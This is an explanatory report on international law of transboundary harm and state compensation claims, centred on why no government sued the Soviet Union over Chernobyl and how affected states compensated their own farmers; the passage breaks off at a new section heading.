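# Why states rarely claim compensation for cross-border disasters, and what this means for AI

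## How one state can claim compensation from another

Transboundary harm is damage to people, property or nature in one state caused by an activity in another, for example through smoke, a river spill or nuclear fallout. Under international law, the state that suffers the damage (the affected state) can sometimes claim compensation from the state where the harm originated (the source state), but governments seldom do so. None brought a claim against the Soviet Union over the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, although the fallout reached much of Europe. When victims of other accidents abroad did receive money, it came more often from a company or their own government than from the source state. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because a serious failure of an AI system built in one country could do damage in many others at once.

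An interstate claim is a formal demand by one government for compensation from another, made through diplomacy, arbitration or a court. It rests on the rule that a state must not let activities on its territory, or elsewhere under its control, cause significant harm in other states.

### The no-harm rule and due diligence

Lawyers usually trace the rule to the Corfu Channel case. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible. As Van Dyke (2006) recounts in *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*, Albania had known of the danger but had not announced it. The Court relied on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of others, and did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

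That case did not concern pollution, but an arbitral tribunal had already applied much the same idea to fumes from a Canadian smelter in the Trail Smelter award. In 1972, governments at the UN conference in Stockholm applied the idea to the environment in general when they adopted Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration. Under this principle, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration has almost the same wording. Neither declaration is a treaty, but in 1996 the ICJ described the duty as part of the general body of international law, so it binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

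In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ repeated that the duty to "ensure" concerns a state's conduct, not the results. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but it does not breach the duty merely because harm happens anyway. This standard of care, called due diligence, includes suitable laws and some vigilance in enforcing them, risk assessments, and notice to neighbouring states where appropriate. How much it requires depends on the risk, the science and what the state is able to do.

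Van Dyke cites a textbook formula for the standard, the conduct one would expect of a good government, and acknowledges that critics find it elusive. The critics have a point, because a standard that varies with the source state's means gives claimants no fixed line to measure that state's conduct against. Some writers have wanted a stricter rule. Van Dyke quotes the lawyer M. B. Akehurst, for whom running a smelter is lawful but discharging its fumes is not. On that view, the damage itself comes close to proving the breach. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's wording in 2025, under which a state is responsible only if it failed to take measures within its power.

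Companies run most of the plants that could cause a serious accident, and their conduct does not automatically count as the state's. But under the opinion, a state's failure to regulate a private business can itself be a breach. A claimant can therefore focus on what the ministry and the inspectors did, and need not argue that the company was acting for the government.

### Three grounds for payment

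Suppose a factory upstream burns down. The firefighters' water washes pesticide into a river, which carries it over the border, where it kills fish and shuts a city's waterworks. Somebody might have to pay on any of three legal grounds, and each requires different proof.

State responsibility is a state's duty to make good the harm caused by its breach of international law. The downstream government must show that the upstream authorities fell short. For example, nobody may have inspected the site for years, the permit may not have required a basin to catch contaminated water, or the warning may have gone out two days late. The downstream government need not show bad intent. Van Dyke, drawing on the work of the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, notes that an omission counts as much as an act. If the inspectors did their work and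 the fire broke out anyway, the claim fails, however large the damage. If the claim succeeds, reparation should wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act as far as possible, a standard set by a 1928 judgment in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów.

International liability is a duty to compensate even where the state has broken no rule. The downstream government would have to prove its damage and show that the fire caused it, but would not have to prove anything about the inspectors' conduct. Such a duty generally requires a treaty, and no general treaty makes a state pay without fault for a fire at an ordinary factory.

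Governments had the chance to make states liable for cross-border harm even without a breach of international law. The International Law Commission took this up as a separate topic in 1978, and Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes how the proposals narrowed. Julio Barboza, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, at first relied on strict liability (liability without fault) for the source state itself. The objection was that the activities in question were lawful. Developing countries also did not want to answer for risks that a foreign multinational managed and that they could not assess. They had in mind the gas leak at Bhopal, where the plant was in India but the American company Union Carbide controlled it. By the mid-1990s Barboza was proposing to put no-fault liability on the operator and to hold the state responsible only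 for its own lack of diligence. The Commission ended with articles on prevention in 2001 and non-binding principles on allocating loss in 2006.

*Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability*, a book chapter on environmental harm, attributes this outcome to political opposition from many states. States have still agreed to strict liability by treaty in some fields, and *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) lists nuclear energy, oil pollution and space objects. Of these treaties, only the space treaty places liability directly on a state, while the nuclear and oil treaties place it mainly on the plant operator or the shipowner.

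Civil liability is the liability of a company or person to victims under national private law. The fishermen and the waterworks sue the factory's owner, and the downstream government can join them as another claimant to recover its own costs. The claimants must prove damage, causation and, under some countries' laws, negligence. They also need a court that will hear foreigners' claims and an owner with assets or insurance. Treaties that govern such suits usually aim for "prompt and adequate" compensation, which can be less than full compensation. They often cap what an operator owes, partly so that insurers can price the risk. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* points out that an award is not adequate if the responsible party cannot or will not pay it.

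None of these grounds excludes the others. After a single fire, for example, a suit against the company and a claim against the government can proceed at the same time.

### The steps of an interstate claim

Much of the damage on the river has fallen on private people, who cannot normally bring an international claim against the upstream state under the no-harm rule. Their own government has to present their losses as its own claim, which is called diplomatic protection. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the ICJ held that a state alone decides whether to protect its nationals, how far, and when to stop. International law therefore allows a government to drop a claim over one fishing season to protect a gas contract. If the government does claim and win, it receives the money, and international law has traditionally let it decide how much to give the victims. The government can claim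 for its own costs, such as trucking in drinking water, without using diplomatic protection.

The claimant state then has to prove the breach, but most of the evidence, such as permits, inspection reports and the fire brigade's log, is in the source state's files. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory. This helps when documents are missing, but the claimant still has to show what a careful government would have done differently.

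The claimant state must also prove that the breach caused its injury. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, so showing that the fire caused the damage is not enough. If the permit should have required a catch basin, but the basin would have overflowed anyway, the failure to require it caused none of the damage downstream.

Putting a figure on the loss is often easier than it looks. Compensation covers damage to the state or its nationals that a court can assess in money. Since the International Court of Justice's 2018 judgment between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it can also cover damage to the environment itself. Where the evidence leaves the extent of the damage uncertain, the Court may exceptionally award a global sum on equitable grounds. Other awards are for exact amounts. Van Dyke cites the case of the *Saiga*, a ship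 that Guinea detained, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded Saint Vincent and the Grenadines $2,123,357 for the detention, the damage to the ship and the injuries to its crew.

No international court has automatic authority to decide a claim between states. The ICJ can rule on a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, whether by a standing declaration, a clause in a treaty that covers the dispute, or a specific agreement to submit that dispute. Arbitration also requires both states' consent. Fewer than half of the UN's members have a standing declaration in force, and many of those declarations contain exceptions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one.

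An otherwise sound claim usually lacks the source state's consent to be sued. Before an accident, a government has little reason to accept suits it cannot foresee. Afterwards, the source state knows it is likely to lose and can refuse. Governments can also withdraw their consent to future suits, as France did in January 1974, eight months after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. An affected state may therefore have an excellent case but no court or tribunal to hear it. It can still negotiate, which may lead to an ex gratia payment, made without accepting any legal duty to pay.

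The affected state can rarely get round this by suing in its own courts, because state immunity shields a state from most suits in another state's courts. That immunity protects the upstream government, but not a private company that owned the factory.

A state that wins compensation must still collect it. ICJ judgments bind the parties, but the Court cannot enforce them. The winning state's formal recourse is to ask the Security Council to act, and any permanent member can veto that. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* cites this limited enforceability as one reason environmental lawyers were long wary of international courts. Britain's experience supports that concern, since it won £843,947 from Albania in 1949 but the two governments settled the debt only in 1992.

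### The climate opinion of July 2025

The ICJ gave its fullest recent account of these rules on 23 July 2025. In 2023 the UN General Assembly had asked it what obligations states have to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow when they cause significant harm. The no-harm rule developed through cases about minefields and smelters, and it is harder to apply to climate change because every state both contributes to the problem and is harmed by it. Some governments argued that the rule covers only direct cross-border damage, and some that the climate treaties had displaced the general law of state responsibility. The judges unanimously rejected both arguments.

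The Court held that a state breaches its obligations if it fails to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm, or breaks a treaty commitment, but that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself. It called the diligence standard for the climate "stringent". A state may breach that standard by failing to limit what private companies emit, and fossil fuel subsidies or exploration licences may be part of the failure.

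The Court held that a state can be responsible for a breach without proof of damage, and that causation matters only when a claimant asks for reparation. Some governments had argued that causation was impossible to establish for so diffuse a harm, and others that it should be presumed, but the Court rejected both positions. A claimant has to show that a flood or heatwave is attributable to human-caused climate change, which scientific evidence can often establish, and then how far the damage was caused by the wrongful conduct of a particular state. The Court conceded that the link between a state's conduct and the damage is "more tenuous" than for local pollution, and left it to be proved case by case.

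The Court also held that an injured state may pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing them all. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026), the Court accepted the principle of shared responsibility but left the hardest part, a workable method for dividing compensation among the responsible states, for others to solve.

Reparation can mean restitution, such as rebuilding infrastructure or restoring an ecosystem. Where that is impossible, it means compensation, and it may also include satisfaction, such as a formal apology. The Court did not say which states owe compensation or how much. It also treated liability without a breach as outside the question it was asked, so the opinion provides no new basis for a claim against a source state that had taken every reasonable precaution. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement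 in 2015, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The Court held that the general rules on state responsibility still apply, but the wording suggests that governments were reluctant to create a treaty right to compensation.

An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN body. It has no parties, is not binding as a judgment is, and cannot order anyone to pay. *Climate*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the ICJ's climate opinion as a reference for national and international courts, with nearly 3,000 climate lawsuits under way in some 60 countries. The Court classed the duty to protect the climate as one that each state owes to all the others, so any state may invoke a breach, though only an injured state may claim reparation for itself. But the opinion does not give any court jurisdiction, and the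 ICJ had already held in a 1995 case about East Timor that a duty of this kind does not remove the need for a state's consent. The UN climate convention lets states agree in advance that other parties may take them to the ICJ or to arbitration, but very few have done so.

On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/263 welcoming the opinion, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The United States voted against it, objecting that the text treated non-binding conclusions as binding obligations. Saudi Arabia wanted climate duties confined to the climate treaties. *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2026), the draft that was adopted, repeats the Court's finding on full reparation and asks the Secretary-General for a report on ways to advance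 compliance, "without implying any determination of responsibility".

Earlier drafts went much further. ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, an analysis from a Russian research centre, describes proposals for an international register of climate damage and for ways to resolve reparation claims, possibly through a new mechanism under the Assembly. Negotiators dropped both, and the analysis suggests that European votes depended on their removal. That explanation calls for some caution because Russia voted against the resolution, but Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* also reported that the register was removed. The Secretary-General's report is due in the session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly will return to the subject in the following session.

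Courts have moved faster. *Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that in January 2026 residents of the Caribbean island of Bonaire won a ruling in a Dutch court that the Netherlands must do more against climate change, and that the judges drew on the opinion. The ruling is under appeal. The pending compensation suits in the article are all civil claims against companies. Typhoon victims from the Philippines are suing Shell in Britain, and Pakistani farmers hit by the 2022 floods are suing the energy company RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials in Germany.

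## Chernobyl: why no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Unlike the climate claimants, victims abroad had no company to sue, because the Soviet state owned and ran the plant. Within four months, Soviet officials told an international meeting that the plant's staff had broken basic operating rules. Several governments considered an interstate claim, which looked like the natural remedy. West Germany demanded money and Britain formally reserved its right to claim, but no government went further.

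### A warning from Sweden

The staff were using a planned shutdown to test whether a turbine cut off from its steam would keep spinning long enough to supply the plant with emergency power. The reactor exploded at 1:23 on a Saturday morning, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing that weekend.

On Monday 28 April, a worker at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, set off an alarm by walking past a radiation detector. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* recounts that the managers could not find the source and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Sweden's defence research institute was also analysing an air sample from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances in it pointed to a reactor accident, and the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. According to a Swedish report held by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in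 Washington, the institute passed on its conclusions at about one in the afternoon and listed Chernobyl among five possible Soviet sites. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) describes a CIA memo showing that the agency also first heard of the accident from Sweden.

The Soviet Union confirmed the accident late that night, more than two and a half days after the explosion, and gave few details. *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law review article by Malone, lists the protests that followed. The twelve members of the European Community complained about the lack of notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear power, sent Moscow a telex on 1 May urgently asking for more information. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, spoke of "an inherent obligation" to inform people across the border. The Ukrainian premier said that officials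 in Moscow had not understood how serious the accident was until 28 April. Malone doubts this because the explosion had blown the roof off the building.

### The losses abroad

Radioactive air reached West Germany on 29 April. The federal government later told parliament that radiation at ground level had risen to twice the natural level in the north and up to ten times in the south (Bundesregierung 1986). Authorities in West Germany and elsewhere restricted sales of milk and vegetables. The European Community first banned fresh food from Eastern Europe and then set limits for caesium in imports.

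Most of the measurable loss therefore fell on farmers and food traders. Malone collected the early estimates from news agencies. Italian farmers put their losses at $3.3 million a day in May, the Community's import ban cost Poland $1 million that month, and the West German government thought its damage might reach billions. These figures came from interested parties in the first weeks, and nobody had audited them.

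Harm to health was much harder to show. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives a "very tentative" estimate of 10,000 man-sieverts for the collective dose (the sum of all individual doses), or a little over one millisievert per person in Sweden. West Germany's radiation experts at first expected a lifetime dose from the accident equal to about one year's natural exposure, but measurements over the summer suggested that it would be well below that. The government concluded that such doses were too low to cause radiation sickness or any detectable rise in cancer.

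That assessment was meant to reassure the public, but it also narrowed any claim. Contaminated milk that farmers had to pour away is fairly ordinary property damage. If nobody would buy a field of clean lettuce, the loss is purely economic, and Malone notes that international practice did not ordinarily compensate such losses, although various declarations and treaties on pollution provided for compensation.

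### First demands

The West German government set up a group on 5 May to find out whether it could claim for damage to crops. Later that month it demanded that the Soviet Union pay, arguing that German law required West Germany to compensate its own farmers. On 15 May the European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate farmers in Western Europe. The Parliament had no power to bring a claim itself and could only put pressure on governments to bring one.

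Swedish officials also studied whether they could sue Moscow, and by 23 May they were saying that they probably could not. Sweden had raised the alarm and had its own measurements from the first day, so a lack of evidence about the fallout cannot have been the main obstacle. Malone's source for this episode is a news agency report, which does not include the officials' reasoning. Farmers in Italy and Austria were urging their governments to sue, and a few people tried suits of their own.

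### Britain reserves its rights

British policy is unusually easy to follow because members of parliament kept asking about it. The government's first answer in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, is from 21 July 1986. Tim Renton, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that on 10 July Britain had formally reserved its right to claim compensation for both the state and its citizens. The government would present a formal claim, "should we decide to make one", only after it had assessed the full extent of the damage.

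A state risks little by reserving its right to claim. Doing so guards against the later argument that the state gave up its claim by staying silent, and it commits the state to no figure or legal theory. The British government could have filed a claim once it knew the farmers' losses. On 31 October 1989 a member of Parliament asked what compensation Britain had sought to offset its payments to farmers, and the minister replied that the position was the same as on 21 July 1986 (Hansard, 1989). In 1991 the prime minister confirmed that Britain had received no compensation, and added that the Soviet Union did not belong to the international treaties on nuclear liability (Hansard, 1991).

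The fullest explanation came only on 24 January 1996. The questioner was Michael Jopling, who had been agriculture minister at the time of the accident. Sir Nicholas Bonsor, for the Foreign Office, answered that after reserving its rights the government had decided it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims". As Hansard (1996) records, he gave two further reasons. Britain could not rely on the nuclear liability treaties, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia and Ukraine were thinking of joining the Vienna Convention, one of those treaties, but it would not apply to past accidents. (Bonsor dated that convention to 1968, but governments adopted it in 1963.)

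The main reason Bonsor gave was a prediction that the Soviet Union would not pay. He did not say whether it should. His legal point covered only the treaties and left out the general duty to prevent cross-border harm, on which any British claim would have been based. He also did not say when the government decided against a claim. Ministers still described the claim as open in 1989, so the government either decided late or had quietly dropped the idea without changing its official position.

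Another reason for caution does not appear in any of these answers. On 30 June 1986, ten days before the reservation of rights, the news agency United Press International reported that the British agriculture minister had said the government was considering a claim but hesitated because it might set a precedent for Scandinavian countries to demand compensation from Britain over acid rain. Sulphur dioxide, mostly from burning coal, is the main cause of acid rain, and winds carried British emissions across the North Sea.

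The worry made legal sense, because Norway or Sweden could have used the same argument against Britain. Britain could have replied that an accident caused by reckless operation differs from the routine running of power stations. But it would have had to persuade a tribunal of this, and the acid rain dispute concerned years of emissions. The evidence for this motive is thin, since it consists of a single agency report cited in one of Malone's footnotes. Still, the explanation came from a minister while the decision was pending, and a reservation of rights suited a government in that position because it kept a claim possible without requiring Britain to argue in public why the Soviet Union was liable.

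### West Germany turns to treaty reform

The West German government gave its reasons much sooner, in two sentences of its report to the Bundestag of 12 November 1986. It wrote that international bodies, with active German participation, were examining whether claims against the Soviet Union existed, how far they went and how anyone could enforce them. It added that the Soviet Union refused to recognise such claims and that there was no international tribunal to which one side could take the dispute alone. The government was therefore putting more effort into improving the international liability system and bringing in states that had so far stayed outside.

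Six months earlier the same government had been demanding payment. It did not withdraw the demand or concede that the Soviet Union had acted lawfully, and the examination was formally still going on, but the government never brought a case. Like the British answer of 1996, the report treats the claim as impossible to collect and gives no view on its merits.

According to the report, West Germany also wanted strict safety standards for every nuclear power plant, regular inspections by the IAEA and a worldwide liability system, all of which depended on Soviet cooperation. About 370 plants were operating in 26 countries, and the government argued that closing its own 21 would not protect Germans from an accident elsewhere. A lawsuit could have made Soviet cooperation harder to get, though the government did not give this as a reason for not suing.

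### The Soviet answer

Soviet officials at first denied that there was much damage to compensate. In early May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets*, Radio Moscow called the damage at the reactor "insignificant", and the government blamed foreign alarm on falsification by Western governments and media. By June the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was proposing international cooperation on safer reactors and help for accident victims. But his officials repeated that the Soviet Union owed other European countries nothing for damage to their agriculture. According to Malone, they argued that the reactions of the press, consumers and governments had caused those losses, not radiation.

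Gorbachev was more conciliatory in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, which he sent to the head of the IAEA after a television speech on 14 May. He acknowledged that governments had paid too little attention to the "material, moral and psychological damage" that nuclear accidents cause, and said this should be put right. In the same paragraph he asked for an end to attempts to use accidents to heighten tension between states.

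The Soviet delegation set out a fuller position on 25 September 1986 in proposals to a special IAEA conference, which appear in the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime for the Safe Development* (1986). The eighth proposal was a possible treaty on the liability of states. It could cover the cross-border effects of nuclear accidents, as well as "material, moral and political damage caused by unwarranted action" that a state took on the pretext of protecting itself, such as spreading false information or imposing unjustified restrictions. Under such a treaty, a country that banned food imports after an accident might have owed money to the country where the reactor stood.

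The Soviet government agreed that liability between states could be negotiated in future, but denied that it already owed anything. In the same document, it even suggested that common radiation limits could help justify claims for damage after a cross-border release. No such limits existed in April 1986, which gave some force to its argument about overreaction. The West German government admitted in its report that authorities at home and abroad had issued conflicting advice based on different limits. A Soviet lawyer could have challenged a claim by pointing out that the same milk was treated as safe on one side of a border and dangerous on the other.

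The argument is weakest for the first days, when those bans began. Governments had to choose precautions without knowing what had burned, how much radioactive material was still escaping or when it would stop. Only the Soviet authorities could have told them, and a state that withholds such information has weak grounds to complain that its neighbours were too careful. The argument is stronger for restrictions that governments kept after they had good measurements.

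### How strong was the legal case?

A claimant could have argued that the Soviet Union had breached its duty of care in running the reactor. Soviet experts supplied most of the proof themselves in a long written report, which they presented at the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna at the end of August 1986. The plan for the turbine test required a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, but the staff began it at about 200, a level at which the rules forbade them to run the reactor. They had also shut off the emergency cooling system and bypassed the automatic shutdown. Because the staff worked for a state enterprise, a claimant would not have needed to show that officials had failed to supervise a private company.

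The Soviet leadership had stronger evidence against itself in its files. On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the official investigation, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous" by design. According to Savranskaya, he reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet power units during the previous five-year plan, 381 of them at stations with this type of reactor. He also named the ministry and institutes that shared the blame. The summary that Soviet experts gave in Vienna seven weeks later blamed the scale of the disaster on the staff. Foreign governments could not have used the Politburo record, which remained secret until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but they hardly needed it. The admitted staff errors were already enough to argue a lack of due care.

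The late warning was a possible second breach. In May 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that Edith Brown Weiss, a professor at Georgetown University, argued from the Corfu Channel case that a state must give "timely and adequate notice" of such an accident. She said the notice must include enough information for others to assess the risk and protect themselves. Malone considered the Soviet duty to warn mainly a moral one, but acknowledged that some scholars saw a legal rule emerging.

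Even with a clear rule, a claim over the warning alone would probably have recovered little, because no warning could have kept the fallout off the fields, whereas in Corfu Channel a warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield. An earlier warning might have let farmers move cattle indoors and given authorities time to prepare advice, so a claimant could have asked for the losses that those steps would have avoided. Sweden had the best case here, since it detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident. The cloud reached West Germany the day after the announcement, so a German claim would have had to rest on how poor Moscow's information was.

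Lawyers disagreed about whether a state had to pay for cross-border pollution at all unless it had signed a treaty. Phillip Trimble of the University of California told the Los Angeles Times that many international lawyers would like such a principle, but that it was "not established as a matter of law". Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible under international law. She set out three possible grounds: a failure to take reasonable care, pollution beyond what neighbours can fairly be expected to bear, and strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activities, which she called the most tenuous.

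Malone had the stronger argument, at least in hindsight. Trimble could fairly point out that there were few precedents and that the smelter arbitration depended on a special agreement between two governments, but ten years later the ICJ recognised the duty as part of general international law. The dispute about strict liability mattered less for Chernobyl than it would have for an unexplained accident, because a claimant could show fault.

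But no court could hear the case. The Soviet Union had never accepted the general jurisdiction of the ICJ, and arbitration would have needed its agreement. The IAEA's founding statute allows members to take disputes about the statute to the ICJ, but the agency's safety standards were only recommendations, so a state did not breach the statute by ignoring them. Some of the lawyers in the newspaper's report thought the Soviet government might pay voluntarily to improve its image. It had paid Canada $3 million after one of its satellites scattered radioactive debris there in 1978, but it made no such offer after Chernobyl.

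### Why the nuclear liability treaties did not help

British ministers twice pointed out that the Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability. The two main ones were the Paris Convention of 1960, which came from the organisation that later became the OECD and covered much of Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which came from the IAEA and was open to all countries. By the time of the accident, only about ten states had joined the Vienna Convention, none of them a major nuclear power. The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty, though it was a member of the IAEA.

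Membership in the Vienna Convention would have helped the victims less than those answers implied. The convention makes the plant's operator strictly liable, with exceptions for events such as war and, usually, exceptional natural disasters. If the operator's insurance is too small, the state must pay the rest, but only up to the limit on the operator's liability. In 1986 a country could set that limit as low as $5 million per accident, far less than the losses West Germany alone expected.

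The place of trial would have been another difficulty. Malone notes in a footnote, correcting her main text, that the courts of the country where the accident happened hear the claims, so a Welsh sheep farmer would have had to sue in the Soviet Union. Even that right was doubtful for most West Europeans, because their governments had joined only the Paris Convention, and governments did not link it to the Vienna Convention until 1988.

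The type of loss was also a problem, because the Vienna Convention covered death, injury and property damage but left other losses to the law of the court that heard the case. The Paris Convention had a similar gap. A guide to Swedish nuclear liability law on the legal website Mondaq attributes the Paris Convention's 2004 amendments to Chernobyl, which had led to claims that the existing definition of damage did not cover. The amendments did not take effect until 2022, almost 36 years after the accident.

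### Two conventions in five months

Governments moved much faster on warnings. According to a joint study by the IAEA and the OECD (2006), the accident had a decisive influence on international nuclear law, and the first results were two treaties. Experts began drafting them in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished on 15 August. A special conference of 94 states adopted both on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion, and 51 states signed them at once.

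The first treaty, on early notification, requires a state that has a nuclear accident to alert the countries it may affect, directly or through the IAEA. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material, among other things. In June neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had seemed willing to report military accidents if that meant revealing secrets, but at the conference the nuclear-armed states said that they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons. The second treaty, on assistance, sets up a framework for states to help one another after a nuclear or radiological emergency.

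The notification treaty came into force on 27 October 1986. The Soviet Union had already acted in line with it in early October, when it promptly informed the United States that one of its submarines, carrying nuclear weapons, was in trouble off Bermuda. In 1981, by contrast, other governments had shown little interest when the United States made a similar proposal at the United Nations.

Neither treaty gave the victims of an accident a right to compensation. West Germany, supported by several other states, had asked the conference to endorse the principle that the polluter pays and a worldwide liability system. The conference did not settle the question and passed it to the IAEA's governing board with other unfinished proposals. The IAEA's *Statement Issued by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1986), which gives the Soviet government's view of the conference three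 days later, praises both treaties but does not mention compensation.

Governments agreed on a duty to warn faster than on liability because warning costs little and every government could expect to benefit from it. Under a liability agreement, any country with reactors might have to pay compensation, including countries that had suffered from the fallout. The Soviet Union could also support a future duty to warn without conceding that it had broken one in April. The new treaty even gave it an argument that no such duty had existed before.

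Some Soviet allies also thought the two treaties were not enough. Poland had lost export earnings through the Community's import ban. Its delegate welcomed the treaties in the United Nations General Assembly in 1987 but said they did not govern international liability. The delegate called for a convention on the liability of states to follow soon, but governments have never adopted one.

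## Chernobyl: who paid for the damage abroad

No state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union, and there was no liability treaty to rely on, so farmers and traders abroad bore their own losses unless someone else compensated them, as their governments did in several countries. A few victims sued the Soviet Union themselves, and the governments of countries where fallout had landed later helped pay to make the reactor site safe.

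### Affected states pay their own people

West Germany had a compensation scheme running within four weeks of the explosion. On 21 May 1986 the interior minister set out how to claim under section 38 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the federal government to cover certain nuclear damage from abroad. The government told parliament that its administrative office had paid out DM 209 million under that section by October.

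Two further schemes covered losses for which the Act gave no right to money. The government called these payments a matter of fairness (*Billigkeit*), which made them similar to ex gratia payments, but domestic. One scheme, for vegetable growers, began on 2 June and had paid DM 71 million by October. The other began in August and covered other kinds of loss. The federal states ran it and bore a third of the cost, and the federal government had budgeted DM 125 million for it by October. Because that amount was a budget, adding the figures for all three schemes together overstates what victims had received by then. By April 1987 total payments had reached about DM 436 million, well short of the billions the government had at first feared, though payments are only a rough guide to losses.

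The legal basis of a payment mattered a good deal to applicants, as fruit growers found in the summer of 1986. The Greens took up their case in parliament, and the Bundesregierung (federal government) replied in *Rechtliche Interpretation durch den Bundesumweltminister in bezug auf die radioaktive Belastung* (1986) that growers could in principle use the Atomic Energy Act if their fruit exceeded the European limit for caesium. Each grower had to prove that the authorities had seized the fruit for that reason, or that it had been destroyed or sold off for a lesser use. Strawberry and currant growers had mostly lost money because customers stopped buying. They got nothing, not even on grounds of fairness, because the government had repeatedly said that berries were safe to eat.

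The government seems to have compensated only losses that its own measures and advice had caused. This was defensible as domestic policy, but it would have been awkward in an interstate claim, because the Soviet Union maintained that Western reactions had caused the damage, and West Germany's payments largely followed its own restrictions. West Germany's argument in May 1986, that its law obliged it to compensate its farmers, also applied only to the payments under the Act. Soviet lawyers could have argued that Bonn had chosen to make the other payments for its own reasons.

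Switzerland argued for much longer over much less money. Its authorities had mostly issued advice, chiefly for pregnant women and small children, and had banned only fishing in Lake Lugano, from September 1986. The ban affected 31 professional fishermen, five of them full-time. *Catastrophe de Tchernobyl. Indemnités* (1987), the record of a parliamentary debate on 17 December 1987, shows that the committee's spokesmen accepted the fishermen's legal right to compensation under the Swiss law on nuclear liability. For everyone else, the government was offering an "act of solidarity" like the one it had made after the 1976 drought. It wanted to limit this to small farms that had nothing else to sell and whose survival the accident might have threatened.

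By the time of that debate, both chambers had voted to cover part of the losses, but they still disagreed about which vegetable growers to compensate. The growers and dealers had first asked for about 10 million francs and then for 3 million, while the government had wanted to give them nothing. In October the National Council, the lower house, had voted to include all growers, which brought the whole package to about 3.5 million francs. The upper house wanted to help only small farms in hardship, for a total of 2.7 million, most of it for vegetables. Keepers of sheep and goats would get about 900,000 francs, the fishermen 100,000 so far, and five growers of medicinal herbs some 4,000 between them. The National Council's committee recommended the cheaper version by 12 votes to 7.

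One of the spokesmen, Schmidhalter, said that fish were the only Swiss food that had become unfit to eat. He said shoppers had changed their habits and had become more nervous because of reactions abroad, above all in West Germany, where the authorities had told farmers to plough in and destroy crops. A Swiss lettuce grower's loss could therefore have resulted from a combination of the Soviet accident, the West German response and Swiss shoppers' choices. This account would have helped the Soviet Union contest a claim, because a claimant state would have had to separate these causes before an international court. The Swiss parliament could decide what it thought was fair without separating them.

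In October 1987 the Swiss National Council called on the government to demand reparation from Moscow, and at the end of that month Edouard Brunner, a senior Swiss diplomat, raised the matter on an official visit. Soviet officials repeated their 1986 answer that they owed nothing for this accident but would discuss rules for future ones. Claude Frey, the other spokesman, told the chamber that Brunner had been unsuccessful.

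Vegetable growers lost a few weeks' sales, but people who grazed animals on poor upland soils lost income for years, because caesium stayed in the plants their animals ate. In Wales the authorities had restricted 4,100 square kilometres after the accident. In April 1998 about an eighth of that area was still restricted, and the government had paid Welsh farmers over £8.9 million, according to *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m* (Brady, 1998). That figure excludes the rest of Britain. Sweden's reindeer feed on lichen, which takes up caesium readily. *Damaged deer*, in The Independent, reported that seven years after the accident the Swedish government was about to compensate herders yet again, this time because 2,700 carcasses from the latest cull had exceeded the limit.

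These slow losses also made it hard for the British government to act on its 1986 position that it would decide on a claim once it knew the full extent of the damage. Britain did not lift its last restrictions on sheep until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### A claim over a garden in Bonn

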